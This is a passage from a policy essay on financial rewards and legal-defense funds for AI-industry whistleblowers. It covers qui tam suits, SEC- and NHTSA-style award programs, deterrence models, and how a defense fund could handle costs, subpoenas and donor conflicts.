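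Zafirov and the Justice Department reply that whistleblowers are private people pursuing their own interests. Defenders of qui tam suits can also cite similar laws from the founding era, though these didn't persuade the trial judge. Their best answer to the complaint about supervision may be that the government can take over a suit or have it dismissed. Judges must allow a dismissal in "all but the most exceptional cases". This power ended Jackson's suit and makes the Act less dependable for AI insiders, but it may also help qui tam suits survive.

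Three Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, said in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against qui tam suits. The court needs four votes to hear a case and a majority to decide it. It turned down one opportunity to take up the issue in May 2026. *Tick Tock* (Sievert, Harris and colleagues, 2026) gives November 30 as the deadline for asking the court to review the Zafirov decision, and no request seems to have become public by early December.

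Other cases could reach the court first. The Third Circuit heard a challenge to a $1.64 billion verdict in March 2026 and sent the parties to mediation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Another challenge is before the Fifth Circuit, where two judges have called for reconsidering the question. Dinsmore notes that the Justice Department has entered that case to defend qui tam suits.

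The dispute is already delaying whistleblowers' suits. In August 2026 a Florida judge paused a hospital billing suit until the Zafirov decision, according to Mealey's *Dismissal Denied, FCA Case Stayed Pending 11th Circuit Ruling* (2026). An AI insider who sued today might wait five years or more for an award, and the Supreme Court could rule against qui tam suits before then. If it did, the government could still use the insider's evidence to bring its own case, but the insider would probably have no right to a share of any money recovered.

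## Designing a reward program for AI safety reports

The SEC and the False Claims Act pay people who expose deception, so an insider gets nothing for reporting a dangerous model that the company never lied about. A reward program written for AI could pay for reports of the danger itself. The simplest design would copy the SEC and pay 10% to 30% of any fine that a report leads to. But American AI laws allow only small fines, so the rewards would be small too.

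### What a share of today's fines would pay

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU AI Act has a much higher limit, letting the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. None of these laws pays whistleblowers, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act wouldn't either.

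The table shows what a share of each maximum fine would be worth. As in the SEC example, the lawyer takes a third of the award and tax takes 40% of the rest. The last two columns show how likely the largest award would have to be to offset the expected costs of the contractor ($99,000) and the researcher ($1.915 million). The EU row assumes a company with $5 billion in revenue.

| | Highest fine | Award at 10% to 30% | Largest award after fees and tax | Chance the contractor needs | Chance the researcher needs |
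| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, or a first RAISE Act violation | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | $120,000 | 83% | Can't break even |
| Later RAISE Act violation | $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 | $360,000 | 28% | Can't break even |
| EU AI Act | $150 million | $15 million to $45 million | $18 million | 0.6% | 11% |

A single SB 53 fine wouldn't qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million. California could fine a company for several violations at once, but the fines would have to total about $319 million to offset the researcher's expected cost if the chance of an award were 5%.

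New York's legislature originally passed caps of $10 million and $30 million. Even at the $30 million cap, the researcher would have needed a 53% chance of an award to break even. The European figures are far better for the researcher, but they are based on the maximum fine, which regulators rarely impose. If the Commission fined the same company a tenth of the maximum, a 30% share would be worth $1.8 million after fees and tax, and the researcher couldn't break even.

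### How large the reward should be

Givati (2018), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, looks for the smallest reward that would deter a company from breaking the law. It has to satisfy

t·w(t·R, C) − f·w(f·R, C) = g/S

where:

- g is what the company gains by breaking the law;
- S is the sanction if the government punishes it;
- R is the reward;
- C is the personal cost of reporting;
- t is the chance that a true report leads to a sanction;
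- f is the chance that a false report does;
- w is the chance that an employee reports, which rises with the expected reward (t·R for a true report and f·R for a false one) and falls with C.

The left side is the extra risk of punishment a company takes on by breaking the law, and the right side is how large that risk has to be.

Suppose a company would gain $30 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model early, and the sanction is $150 million. To deter the company, skipping the test must raise its chance of punishment by at least 20 percentage points. If half of the employees in a position to report would do so, and half of their reports would succeed, a company that skips the test faces a 25% chance of punishment. If a company that runs the test has a 20% chance of a false report, and 5% of false reports succeed, it faces a 1% chance. Skipping the test therefore raises the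 chance of punishment by 24 points, which is enough to deter the company.

With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, g/S would be 30. The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so no reward would be large enough to make the fine a deterrent. A company also suffers from bad publicity and lost customers, which may matter more than the fine. But a legislature that wants rewards to prevent violations has to raise the fines first.

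Because the reward should rise with the ratio of gain to sanction, Givati concludes that minor offenses may call for larger rewards than serious ones, relative to the amount at stake. American tax law adds a 75% penalty to tax unpaid through fraud and 20% to tax unpaid through negligence. For every $100 unpaid, the fraudster risks paying $175 and the negligent taxpayer $120, so deterring negligence requires a higher chance of detection.

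The award should also rise with C, because people who would lose more need more persuading. Givati suggests paying young employees of a start-up more than car workers close to retirement, even for the same information. By that logic, the researcher should get a larger award than the contractor. The SEC's rules partly allow this, since officials can consider unusual hardship the whistleblower suffered. The tax authority's rules have no such provision.

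Beri and Baker (2026) point out in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that if the reward exceeded the fine, the company and the whistleblower could break the law together, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the difference. With a $1 million fine and a $2 million reward, they would share $1 million. The researcher's expected cost is almost twice SB 53's maximum fine, so any reward big enough to offset it would invite this fraud.

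False reports weaken deterrence. If 30% of false reports succeeded in the example above, an innocent company's chance of punishment would rise to at least 6%. The gap would shrink to 19 points and the company would break the law, since it might well be punished even if it complied. Givati's answer is to raise the reward. An extra $1 million is worth $500,000 to an honest employee whose report has a 50% chance of success, but only $300,000 to a liar with a 30% chance, so raising the reward increases true reports faster than false ones.

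But a larger reward also leads to more punishment of innocent companies. Once that harm exceeds the harm the program prevents, Givati would offer no reward and hire inspectors instead. This may be why his earlier paper, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), found that the best reward doesn't rise steadily with either what the whistleblower stands to lose or the risk of false reports. A reward large enough to persuade someone with $4 million of equity at risk might do more harm than it prevents.

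*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* recommends combining larger rewards with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports when retaliation is severe. It also notes that fraudulent reports haven't been a major problem for several American programs.

Large rewards could also change how companies treat their staff. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager finds a safety flaw and decides whether to tell an employee, who could fix it or report it. If the reward is too large, the manager doesn't tell the employee, and the flaw may go unfixed. Managers at an AI company could similarly show alarming test results to fewer people, which would also make it easier to guess who had reported them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* describes another model, in which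 most employees stop reporting problems internally when rewards exceed a certain size. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, considers whether employers might avoid hiring people likely to report them.

These predictions come from theory. Dey and colleagues found no sign that larger payoffs reduced internal reporting under the False Claims Act, though that result may not hold for much larger awards.

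### Lessons from 30 well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker were designing a government office that would collect and reward reports about AI, and they wanted to know what motivates real whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower charity. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri spent 90 to 180 minutes researching most of them, mainly through interviews and news reports.

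Many of the results are ranges because the sources didn't always settle the question:

| | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Moral motives | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motives | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57% to 67% |
| Damage to career | 43% to 57% |
| Benefit to career | 17% to 30% |
| Deterred by social pressure | 47% to 77% |
| Deterred by fear of retaliation | 43% to 83% |
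| Deterred by doubt that anyone would act | 40% to 83% |

The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence against rewards, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The figure also counts people who expected a reward from their employer, such as an auditor who might hope for a promotion. The doubt that anyone would act on a report may be the most useful finding for a program's designers. In Givati's terms, that doubt lowers t, and an office that investigates quickly and publishes its results could raise t without paying anyone more.

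Two of Beri and Baker's ten recommendations are to pay whistleblowers a large share of the sanction and to set sanctions high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law. They suggest paying more than the SEC's share, which is 10% to 30%, unless AI fines are large enough to make up for the careers people give up. They would also forbid retaliation, offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence, and accept anonymous reports. They want the office that receives reports to secure its computers against attack, have enough staff to read its tips, advertise itself through training and press releases, seek endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who aren't sure they have seen a violation.

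An official adviser would be particularly useful in AI, because an engineer often can't tell whether a worrying test result breaks any rule. An adviser would also cost far less than a lawsuit. But the adviser would have to keep the conversation confidential, or asking for advice would be as risky as reporting.

Beri and Baker also warn against making the program too generous at the start, because AI companies might cite its generosity as a reason to resist audits. They suggest widening the program's scope gradually.

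Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample has serious limits. It includes only people who spoke up and were eventually heard, so it leaves out failed reports and people who stayed silent. They looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish. Without it, we can't conclude from the 87% figure that conscience separates people who report from people who don't, because the silent colleagues may have felt just as strongly. Famous cases also probably involve worse retaliation and less anonymity than usual. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, and two of them lost it.

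About 43% of the cases came from government, and 20% came from intelligence work specifically, so many of the whistleblowers had no stock to lose. Thirty cases can help a designer anticipate problems, but they can't show how much a reward would increase reporting.

### The car-safety program

The closest American precedent for paying people to report danger is a program at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can earn 10% to 30% of the money the government collects, if it collects more than $1 million. The report must concern a defect, a breach of safety standards or a failure to notify the regulator, and the problem must be likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

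NHTSA's whistleblower program can reward reports of danger because Congress had already required carmakers to report defective vehicles to the agency and recall them. A carmaker that hides a deadly defect breaks the law even if it never lies to an investor or a government customer. No American law imposes a general duty on AI companies to withdraw dangerous models.

NHTSA made its first award to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer. In 2016 he reported evidence that Hyundai and its sister company Kia were hiding a design flaw that made engines seize and catch fire, according to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021). In November 2020 the companies agreed to penalties of $210 million for recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and giving the regulator inaccurate information. A year later NHTSA awarded Kim $24.3 million, the maximum share.

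He waited about five years. The same award would be worth $9.7 million after fees and tax to the researcher in the earlier example, so a 20% chance of receiving it would be enough to break even. Of the awards considered so far for reports about physical danger, only this one could plausibly sway an AI employee with a lot of equity.

Kim's 30% applied only to the $81 million that the companies paid the government in cash. Part of the rest was money they had to spend on safety, including a new testing laboratory. Thirty percent of the full $210 million would have been $63 million. Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, asked NHTSA to count such spending in future awards. The agency refused, saying that it never collects the money (Federal Register, 2024). An AI law should probably count it. The best outcome of an AI safety report might be an order to spend $50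 million on better safeguards, and under NHTSA's rule the person who made the report would get nothing.

The rules also make awards less certain than the SEC's:

- NHTSA may decide not to pay, even when a report leads to a large penalty.
- It has no deadline for deciding on an award and no dedicated whistleblower office.
- Employees generally have to report internally first if their employer has a system that protects them from retaliation. They can skip this step if they reasonably expect retaliation anyway, if the company already knows about the problem, or for another good reason.
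- Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement loses the award and can face prosecution.

NHTSA says it needs discretion over awards for rare circumstances and that this shouldn't worry prospective whistleblowers. Whistleblowers' lawyers replied that guaranteed awards help people who fear for their livelihoods and make it easier to find a lawyer. The lawyers have the better argument, because someone comparing a likely loss with a possible award will care a great deal about whether the government has to pay.

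Hyundai proposed a waiting period in which a manufacturer could report the problem before the employee did. NHTSA rejected this, reasoning that a company can fix a defect just as quickly if the regulator knows about it. A waiting period would be even worse for AI, since the company could release the model before the period ended.

The program's record since 2021 is poor. Congress created it in December 2015 and gave NHTSA 18 months to write detailed rules. According to Morgan Lewis' *NHTSA Promulgates Final Rule on Whistleblower Program* (2025), the agency proposed the rules in April 2023 and adopted them in December 2024, about seven and a half years late. It then delayed enforcement until March 20, 2025, so that new officials could review them, as Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025) notes. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program*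 page still listed only Kim's award.

The rewards may have attracted reports even though only one was paid in ten years. Some reports may have led to recalls without a large fine, and others may still be under investigation. But an AI employee would reasonably think the chance of payment was low. Congress could avoid some of these problems in an AI program by making awards mandatory, setting a deadline for decisions and funding an office to decide claims.

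### Rewards for reporting chip smuggling

Percentage rewards suit reports of AI chip smuggling much better than reports of dangerous models. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for export violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would run the program. The bill faces the same January deadline as the other bills before Congress.

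The fines can be large because export law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the goods. For an illegal shipment worth $50 million, the maximum fine would be $100 million and the award would be $10 million to $30 million. Even a $10 million award would be worth $4 million after fees and tax. A warehouse or shipping employee with the same expected cost as the contractor would need only a 2.5% chance of receiving it to break even.

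Reports of chip smuggling are also easier to verify than warnings about a model, because investigators can check serial numbers and shipping records or visit the data center where the chips should be. Many of the people who know about smuggling work for resellers and freight companies, so they don't risk losing shares in an AI company by reporting it.

Collecting the fine could be difficult. A smuggler may use a shell company with no money, or keep its assets in a country that won't cooperate, and a whistleblower promised 30% of the fine would then receive nothing. Beri and Baker suggest offering S visas, which admit foreigners who help American law enforcement, to people who report from abroad. An employee in danger might value a visa more than the money.

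Some of the best informants will have taken part in the misconduct they report. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who helped UBS's American clients evade taxes, received a 40-month prison sentence for his role and later a $104 million award for exposing the scheme. Excluding everyone involved would lose valuable evidence, but paying organizers could encourage people to start a scheme in order to report it. Reducing awards according to the person's role, as the SEC does, seems a reasonable compromise.

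These rewards wouldn't help most safety researchers, who know what a model can do but have little reason to know where its chips came from. Rewards for reporting a danger that breaks no law have to be funded by something other than fines.

### Fixed awards from public money

A government can pay for information without fining anyone. The State Department's Rewards for Justice program, for example, offers up to $10 million for information about foreign government hackers who attack American critical infrastructure. Congress could offer similar rewards for information about AI dangers and pay them from the federal budget or a levy on frontier AI companies.

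Insiders could be more likely to receive a fixed award than a share of a fine, and could receive it sooner, because nobody has to win a case first. Suppose an insider with good evidence had a 50% chance of receiving an award, and would pay 40% of it in tax but give no share to a lawyer. The contractor would need an award of $330,000 to break even, and the researcher would need $6.4 million. A levy that raised $50 million a year could fund about 150 of the smaller awards or eight of the larger ones.

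A government laboratory with access to the model would be the best judge of most reports, because it could repeat the test that alarmed the insider. If the laboratory had told the company that the model was safe, someone else should decide on the award, because the laboratory's staff might be reluctant to admit a mistake.

The program could follow the car-safety rule on false statements by prosecuting deliberate lies but not honest mistakes. It should pay only for material that employees had access to in their jobs, and refuse anything they got by breaking into other people's accounts. Congress would also need to extend the federal trade-secret immunity to reports of dangers that don't break any law. Otherwise the government could pay someone for a report and leave them open to a lawsuit for making it.

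The main weakness is that a fixed award doesn't punish the company. Careful and careless companies pay the same levy, and a report might change nothing if the agency can't order a fix. The collusion problem also returns, because any reward is larger than a fine of zero. An engineer could weaken a safeguard, have a friend report it and share the money. Excluding people who caused the danger would help, though they may be hard to identify.

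A program that depends on the annual budget can also run out of money. Congress might cut it after a few quiet years or an embarrassing award, while an insider is relying on it. A levy on AI companies, paid into a separate fund, would be safer, but it would give the companies a reason to lobby for narrow rules on which reports qualify.

### Payment for verified information

A program could pay for facts as it confirms them, without waiting for an agency to judge how dangerous a model is. Britain's tax authority has done something similar. Whistleblower Network News' *Busting the Myths of Whistleblower Rewards* describes it as paying according to the value of the evidence, including tax recovered, losses prevented and investigators' time saved. Counting prevented losses and saved time would suit AI, where a good report may prevent the harm that would have led to a fine.

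An AI agency might pay $50,000 after confirming that a document was genuine and another $250,000 after reproducing the test result in it. If an insider had a 60% chance of receiving both payments and paid 40% tax, the expected value would be $108,000, slightly more than the contractor's expected cost but only about 6% of the researcher's. The first payment could arrive within months, when someone who had lost their job would need it most.

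The agency would need the power to examine the company's records and the model. Otherwise, the company could say that a document was outdated or that it had since fixed the problem, and the agency couldn't check. Independent testers could do the technical work under contract, provided they didn't depend on the company for access or income.

Paying in stages limits the cost of false reports, since a forged document should fail at the first stage. Stolen material is harder to handle. If the price list included documents, some employees would copy as many as they could, including designs unrelated to safety that a competitor or foreign government would want. The agency could reduce this risk by paying for answers to specific questions, such as whether the company ran a particular test, and by sending its own inspectors to get the files.

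This kind of program is likely to pay for too many unimportant facts. Every model fails some tests, and an employee could earn a steady income by reporting minor failures. A high minimum standard would prevent that, but it would bring back the uncertainty that paying for facts was supposed to remove. Software companies face a similar problem with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws, and they address it by paying much more for serious flaws than trivial ones.

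### Privately funded prizes

A charity or a wealthy donor could start a prize without waiting for Congress, and could pay for reports that no agency has the power to investigate. Some prizes for whistleblowers already exist. The Ridenhour Prize for Truth-Telling, for example, has paid $10,000, which would cover only about a tenth of the contractor's expected cost.

A prize has to be large and predictable to influence someone's decision, but offering such a prize is legally risky. In 2015 WikiLeaks tried to raise $100,000 as a reward for the secret text of a trade agreement. A donor who made the same kind of offer for an AI company's documents could face a lawsuit for encouraging employees to break their contracts, and possibly a criminal investigation over trade secrets. An unexpected prize given after a report avoids most of this risk, but it can't have influenced the winner's decision to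 report.

The donor could instead promise a prize for reports that the law protects, such as those to the attorney general or a responsible manager. The applicant's lawyer would confirm that the report went to a proper recipient, and the prize judges would never see confidential material. This might reassure the public that the donor isn't buying secrets, though the company's lawyers could still tell a jury that the whistleblower reported for the money.

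Verifying reports is the hardest part. A private panel can't demand documents or test an unreleased model, so it would have to rely on what became public later, such as an official finding, a court record or the company's own admission. Someone whose warning led the company to quietly fix a problem might never have enough proof to win, even though that is the best result a warning can have. A panel that used looser standards could pay a liar, and unlike a government it couldn't prosecute one. The panel could at least hold back part of the prize for a year and publish its reasons for paying.

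A rival AI company, or an investor betting that a company's shares will fall, could fund a prize to damage that company. The judges should therefore be independent of the donor, and the donor should have no financial interest in the companies concerned. The second condition would rule out many of the people best placed to fund AI prizes, because much of the wealth of donors who care about AI safety came from AI companies.

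## Setting up and running a legal-defense fund

A legal-defense fund can help an insider whose report would never earn a reward, because the fund can pay for a lawyer even if the company broke no law. But whoever runs the fund has to choose cases before the facts are clear, and a single lawsuit can use up the money meant for other insiders.

### The funds open to AI insiders

AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide last updated in November 2025, lists three organizations that give AI insiders free legal advice and grants. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is an American charity that uses the courts and public advocacy to reduce risks from AI and biotechnology. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded it in 2024. Psst.org supports technology workers, and The Signals Network has helped whistleblowers in many industries since 2017. The terms in the table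 come from the guide and its three accompanying AIWI profiles: *LASST*, *Psst.org* and *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*.

| | LASST | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | AI insiders, and supporters such as relatives and journalists | Current and former tech insiders | Individuals in AI, tech, healthcare, finance and other fields |
| Where | Legal matters in the United States | Worldwide | Worldwide |
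| Legal costs it pays | Outside lawyers, court costs, lawsuits, responses to subpoenas, technical experts | Court costs and investigations, with limited help for outside lawyers | Outside lawyers and court costs |
| Other costs it pays | None | Living costs, security, mental health care, media and career help | The same, plus temporary relocation, but no long-term living costs |
| Financial need | Whistleblowers don't have to show it | Case by case | Case by case, taking assets into account |
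| When it pays | Preferably after the expense | Can pay before | Preferably before, with an application taking one or two days |

AIWI gives no budget or maximum grant for any of the funds. The only case count it gives is for The Signals Network's fund, which it says benefits "dozens" of whistleblowers every year across all the industries the network serves.

As described, LASST's fund is the best fit for a safety researcher at an American AI company because it specializes in AI safety and pays for lawsuits as well as advice, but it may no longer be open. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last modified on April 3, 2026, marks the fund "Inactive" without giving a reason. The same directory marked AIWI's guide as active a month later (Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* (2026)), but this shows only that the guide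 was still online. LASST's undated fundraising page describes its court briefs and its campaign over OpenAI's restructuring but doesn't mention a whistleblower fund.

The directory entry is newer than the guide but could be wrong. Insiders should ask LASST whether its fund is still open before relying on it, and donors should ask before starting a similar one. If LASST's fund has closed, The Signals Network is the only one of the three that pays outside lawyers without the limits Psst.org sets.

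### Taking on a case

An insider's first message can do damage if it contains too much. LASST tells people to open a new encrypted email account, stay off work devices and describe their situation only in very general terms. Psst.org asks for more detail, but through an encrypted form that only its lawyers can read, and it doesn't want documents at that stage. These rules protect the fund as well as the insider. If an engineer emailed the fund a file of model designs, the company could accuse the engineer of leaking trade secrets and the fund of receiving them.

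A lawyer should be the first person to read the message. Confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice are normally privileged even if the lawyer never takes the case, which means the other side can't obtain them. A message asking a grants officer for money may not be privileged. All three organizations offer privileged consultations that can begin anonymously.

An insider can't stay anonymous for long, though, because the lawyer has to check for conflicts of interest before hearing the details. A law firm generally can't represent an insider against one of its own clients, and frontier AI companies hire many law firms. A fund should therefore find several firms that do no work for those companies and agree on rates with them before anyone applies. It will need employment lawyers for retaliation claims and trade-secret lawyers for lawsuits brought by the company. It should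 also have a criminal lawyer it can call if an employer alleges theft.

Applicants' interests can also conflict with each other. Suppose the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 had all applied to one fund. They published a joint letter, but one might later want to accept a settlement that required silence, or blame another for a leak. Each would need a separate lawyer. Psst.org faces a similar problem when it matches workers who have similar concerns so they can make a disclosure together. A group is harder to retaliate against than one person, but its members' interests can diverge once the company offers one of them a deal.

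Their case also shows that a fund may have little information when it decides whether to help. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating its policies on sensitive information, but gave no further details, according to the Associated Press. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. A court might take three years to decide who was right, so a fund that waited for the answer would be too late to help. The fund could instead pay a lawyer to read the contracts and any dismissal letters, and then decide whether to fund a claim. The lawyer's review would take about ten hours and cost $7,000 at the $700 an hour used earlier.

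### Paying the lawyer without running the case

When someone other than the client pays a lawyer, the lawyer may be tempted to please the payer. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, allow such payments only if the client gives informed consent, the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the client's information stays confidential. California has a similar rule.

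This means a fund's donors shouldn't choose cases or learn applicants' names. Donors may want a trial because a public verdict would embarrass the company or set a precedent, while the client would rather settle. Whether to settle is the client's decision. LASST pays for lawsuits meant to set precedents, so it's especially important to tell clients in writing that they can settle without losing the grant or having to repay it.

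The fund also needs to limit what its own staff see. A detailed legal bill can reveal a client's strategy, and sharing legal advice with people who don't need it can forfeit attorney-client privilege. The law firm could send the grants committee only a budget and the number of hours worked, and keep the legal analysis in its own files. AIWI says a lawyer can bring in technical experts on the client's behalf so that their conversations are protected too, which is safer than an engineer asking a friend to check a worrying test result.

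LASST prefers to reimburse expenses after they are incurred, which protects it from funding work that is never done. But this can shut out someone who has just lost their salary and can't pay a lawyer first. The simplest solution is for the fund to pay the law firm directly each month, up to an agreed limit. The client then doesn't have to pay first, and the fund can check each bill.

A fund needs rules for when it will stop paying for a long case, and the client should see them before the case begins. The fund could approve money one stage at a time: first advice, then a complaint and negotiation, then discovery, then trial. At the end of each stage, a lawyer who doesn't represent the client would consider whether the claim was still reasonable and what the next stage would cost. If the fund decided to stop, it would pay for about 90 more days while the client looked for other money. Stopping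 in the middle of a stage would be hard on the client and often impractical, because a lawyer who has appeared in court usually needs the judge's permission to withdraw.

A fund should not stop paying because a client rejects a settlement offer the fund likes, since that would give the fund control over the settlement. It can, however, set a maximum on its spending at the start and tell the client, who can then take that limit into account.

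### A budget for one year

The figures below are invented but consistent with the costs used earlier. AIWI says legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, so $75,000 is a reasonable guess for a claim that settles early.

| | Number | Cost of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-hour consultations | 60 | $2,100 | $126,000 |
| Retaliation claims that settle early | 5 | $75,000 | $375,000 |
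| Staff, secure systems, insurance and accounting | | | $300,000 |
| **Total in an ordinary year** | | | **$801,000** |
| Defense against one company lawsuit | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Total with the lawsuit** | | | **$1.801 million** |

Suppose donors give $1 million a year. The fund saves $199,000 in an ordinary year, so it would take about five years to save enough for one big lawsuit. If the chance of such a suit is 20% a year, these suits cost an average of $200,000 a year, and the fund just about breaks even over the long run. But there is a 67% chance that at least one suit arrives during the first five years, so the fund could easily go bankrupt even though its budget balances on average.

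The fund would need a smaller reserve if the lawyers' bills were spread out. A suit that lasted three years would cost about $333,000 a year, of which the fund could pay $199,000 from its normal surplus. A starting reserve of about $400,000 would be enough to survive one suit, as long as a second didn't begin before the fund had rebuilt its reserve. Donors who dislike leaving money idle could sign a binding promise to provide the $400,000 when needed.

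Sharing the cost with other funds also works well. If three funds split the suit equally, each would pay $111,000 a year, which this fund could afford without a reserve. AIWI says existing funds may already divide a person's costs. For example, LASST might pay the lawyers while another fund pays for living expenses or mental health care. AIWI recommends approaching one organization first and letting it coordinate with the others, so that fewer people know about the case.

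Cost-sharing helps less when many cases arrive at once. One company might fire several people in a week, and they would probably all apply to the same few funds. If three dismissed researchers each needed 600 hours of legal work at $700 an hour, their claims would together cost $1.26 million, more than the big lawsuit.

A fund can support many more cases by supplementing contingency fees than by paying for every hour. In the earlier example, a contingency lawyer expected to lose $108,000 on the contractor's claim, even with fee-shifting. A grant of that amount would make the case worth taking, at about a quarter of the full $420,000 cost. Three such grants would total $324,000, less than fully funding one case. This doesn't work for someone the company is suing, because a defendant usually has no winnings to share.

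I think most funds should be willing to pay for some lawsuit defenses, even though defending one lawsuit costs as much as 476 consultations. Lawsuits frighten people a great deal, and few individuals could pay for a defense themselves. A company also has more reason to sue someone who will have to give in.

As a compromise, the fund could promise to cover the first $300,000 of a client's legal costs. That could pay for an early attempt to have the case thrown out, which California makes easier when a company sues someone over speech on a public issue. If the attempt succeeds, the company has to pay the client's legal fees. A claim about copied files might survive the attempt, and the client would then need money from elsewhere.

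### When the company subpoenas the charity

A company that can't get information from an insider may try to get it from the organization helping them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits, including LASST. It sent them as part of its defense against Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company.

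The best-known recipient was Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53. A sheriff's deputy served the subpoena on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his communications about SB 53 with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said Encode had supported Musk in the case without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

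Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit, so it was fair to ask about Musk's money, but the demand for its conversations about a state law is much harder to justify. Encode answered that Musk didn't fund it and that it wouldn't hand anything over, and Calvin said in October 2025 that OpenAI hadn't responded. Under federal rules, someone outside a lawsuit can object to a subpoena in writing, and the side that sent it then has to ask a judge to enforce it. A small charity therefore may not have to comply with a subpoena, but ignoring one is dangerous.

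Even a successful objection costs money. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), free lawyers saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $50,000 bill would use up a quarter of the hypothetical fund's annual surplus. The Midas Project, a one-person group that monitors AI companies, later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A new fund should probably get insurance before it takes a case.

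The Midas Project's experience is also the most worrying for whistleblowers. It had published a long report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and the subpoena covered any documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. The group avoided handing over everything, at least at first. But a request that broad could include an insider's complaint to a defense fund about how OpenAI was run.

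LASST seems to have become a target because of its advocacy. It had helped write Encode's brief and organize a coalition against the restructuring, and OpenAI reportedly asked it for documents about two California bills. This has little to do with paying whistleblowers' lawyers, so a fund would be safer as a separate organization that doesn't campaign or file briefs about the companies its clients work for.

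The fund should also keep few records. Encryption helps protect files from hackers, but a judge can order a charity to decrypt any that aren't privileged. The fund can set a date for deleting messages from people it doesn't help, but it must do so before it expects a subpoena, because destroying records after that could be a crime. Donor lists have some constitutional protection. In 1958 the Supreme Court let the NAACP, a civil rights group, withhold its membership list from Alabama, and courts have since applied similar reasoning to private lawsuits.

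### Donors with a stake in a rival

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether its critics' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the same question is reasonable to ask about a defense fund's backers, especially since Anthropic's listing has created many potential donors.

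If Anthropic shareholders provided 60% of a fund's money, OpenAI's lawyers could tell a jury that a competitor had paid for the case against OpenAI. An Anthropic employee might doubt that the fund would help them, and outsiders could suspect bias if the fund happened to support five people from OpenAI and none from Anthropic.

The fund could refuse donations meant for cases against a particular company and limit any one donor to, say, a fifth of its income. It should sell donated shares immediately so that it doesn't hold a stake in one of the companies. Publishing the names of large donors would answer O'Leary's question in advance, but some donors would then give less or nothing, especially if they feared being subpoenaed themselves. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the things that have unsettled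 foundation leaders. Losing some donors is probably still better than keeping their names secret, because the fund will face these companies in court.

### Documents the insider shouldn't have taken

None of the three organizations supports illegal activity, and LASST refuses anyone who got information by hacking or by tricking people into granting access. A fund that paid such people could encourage theft and might face prosecution. Privilege might not protect its files, because it doesn't cover communications meant to further a crime.

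The rule is harder to apply in many other cases than it is to someone who broke into a colleague's account. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee whom AIWI cites as a whistleblower who achieved a great deal, disclosed tens of thousands of internal documents. A cautious fund would have wanted to know whether her job gave her access to them, whether she broke a contract by copying them and whether whistleblower law excused it, because an employee can break company policy without breaking the law.

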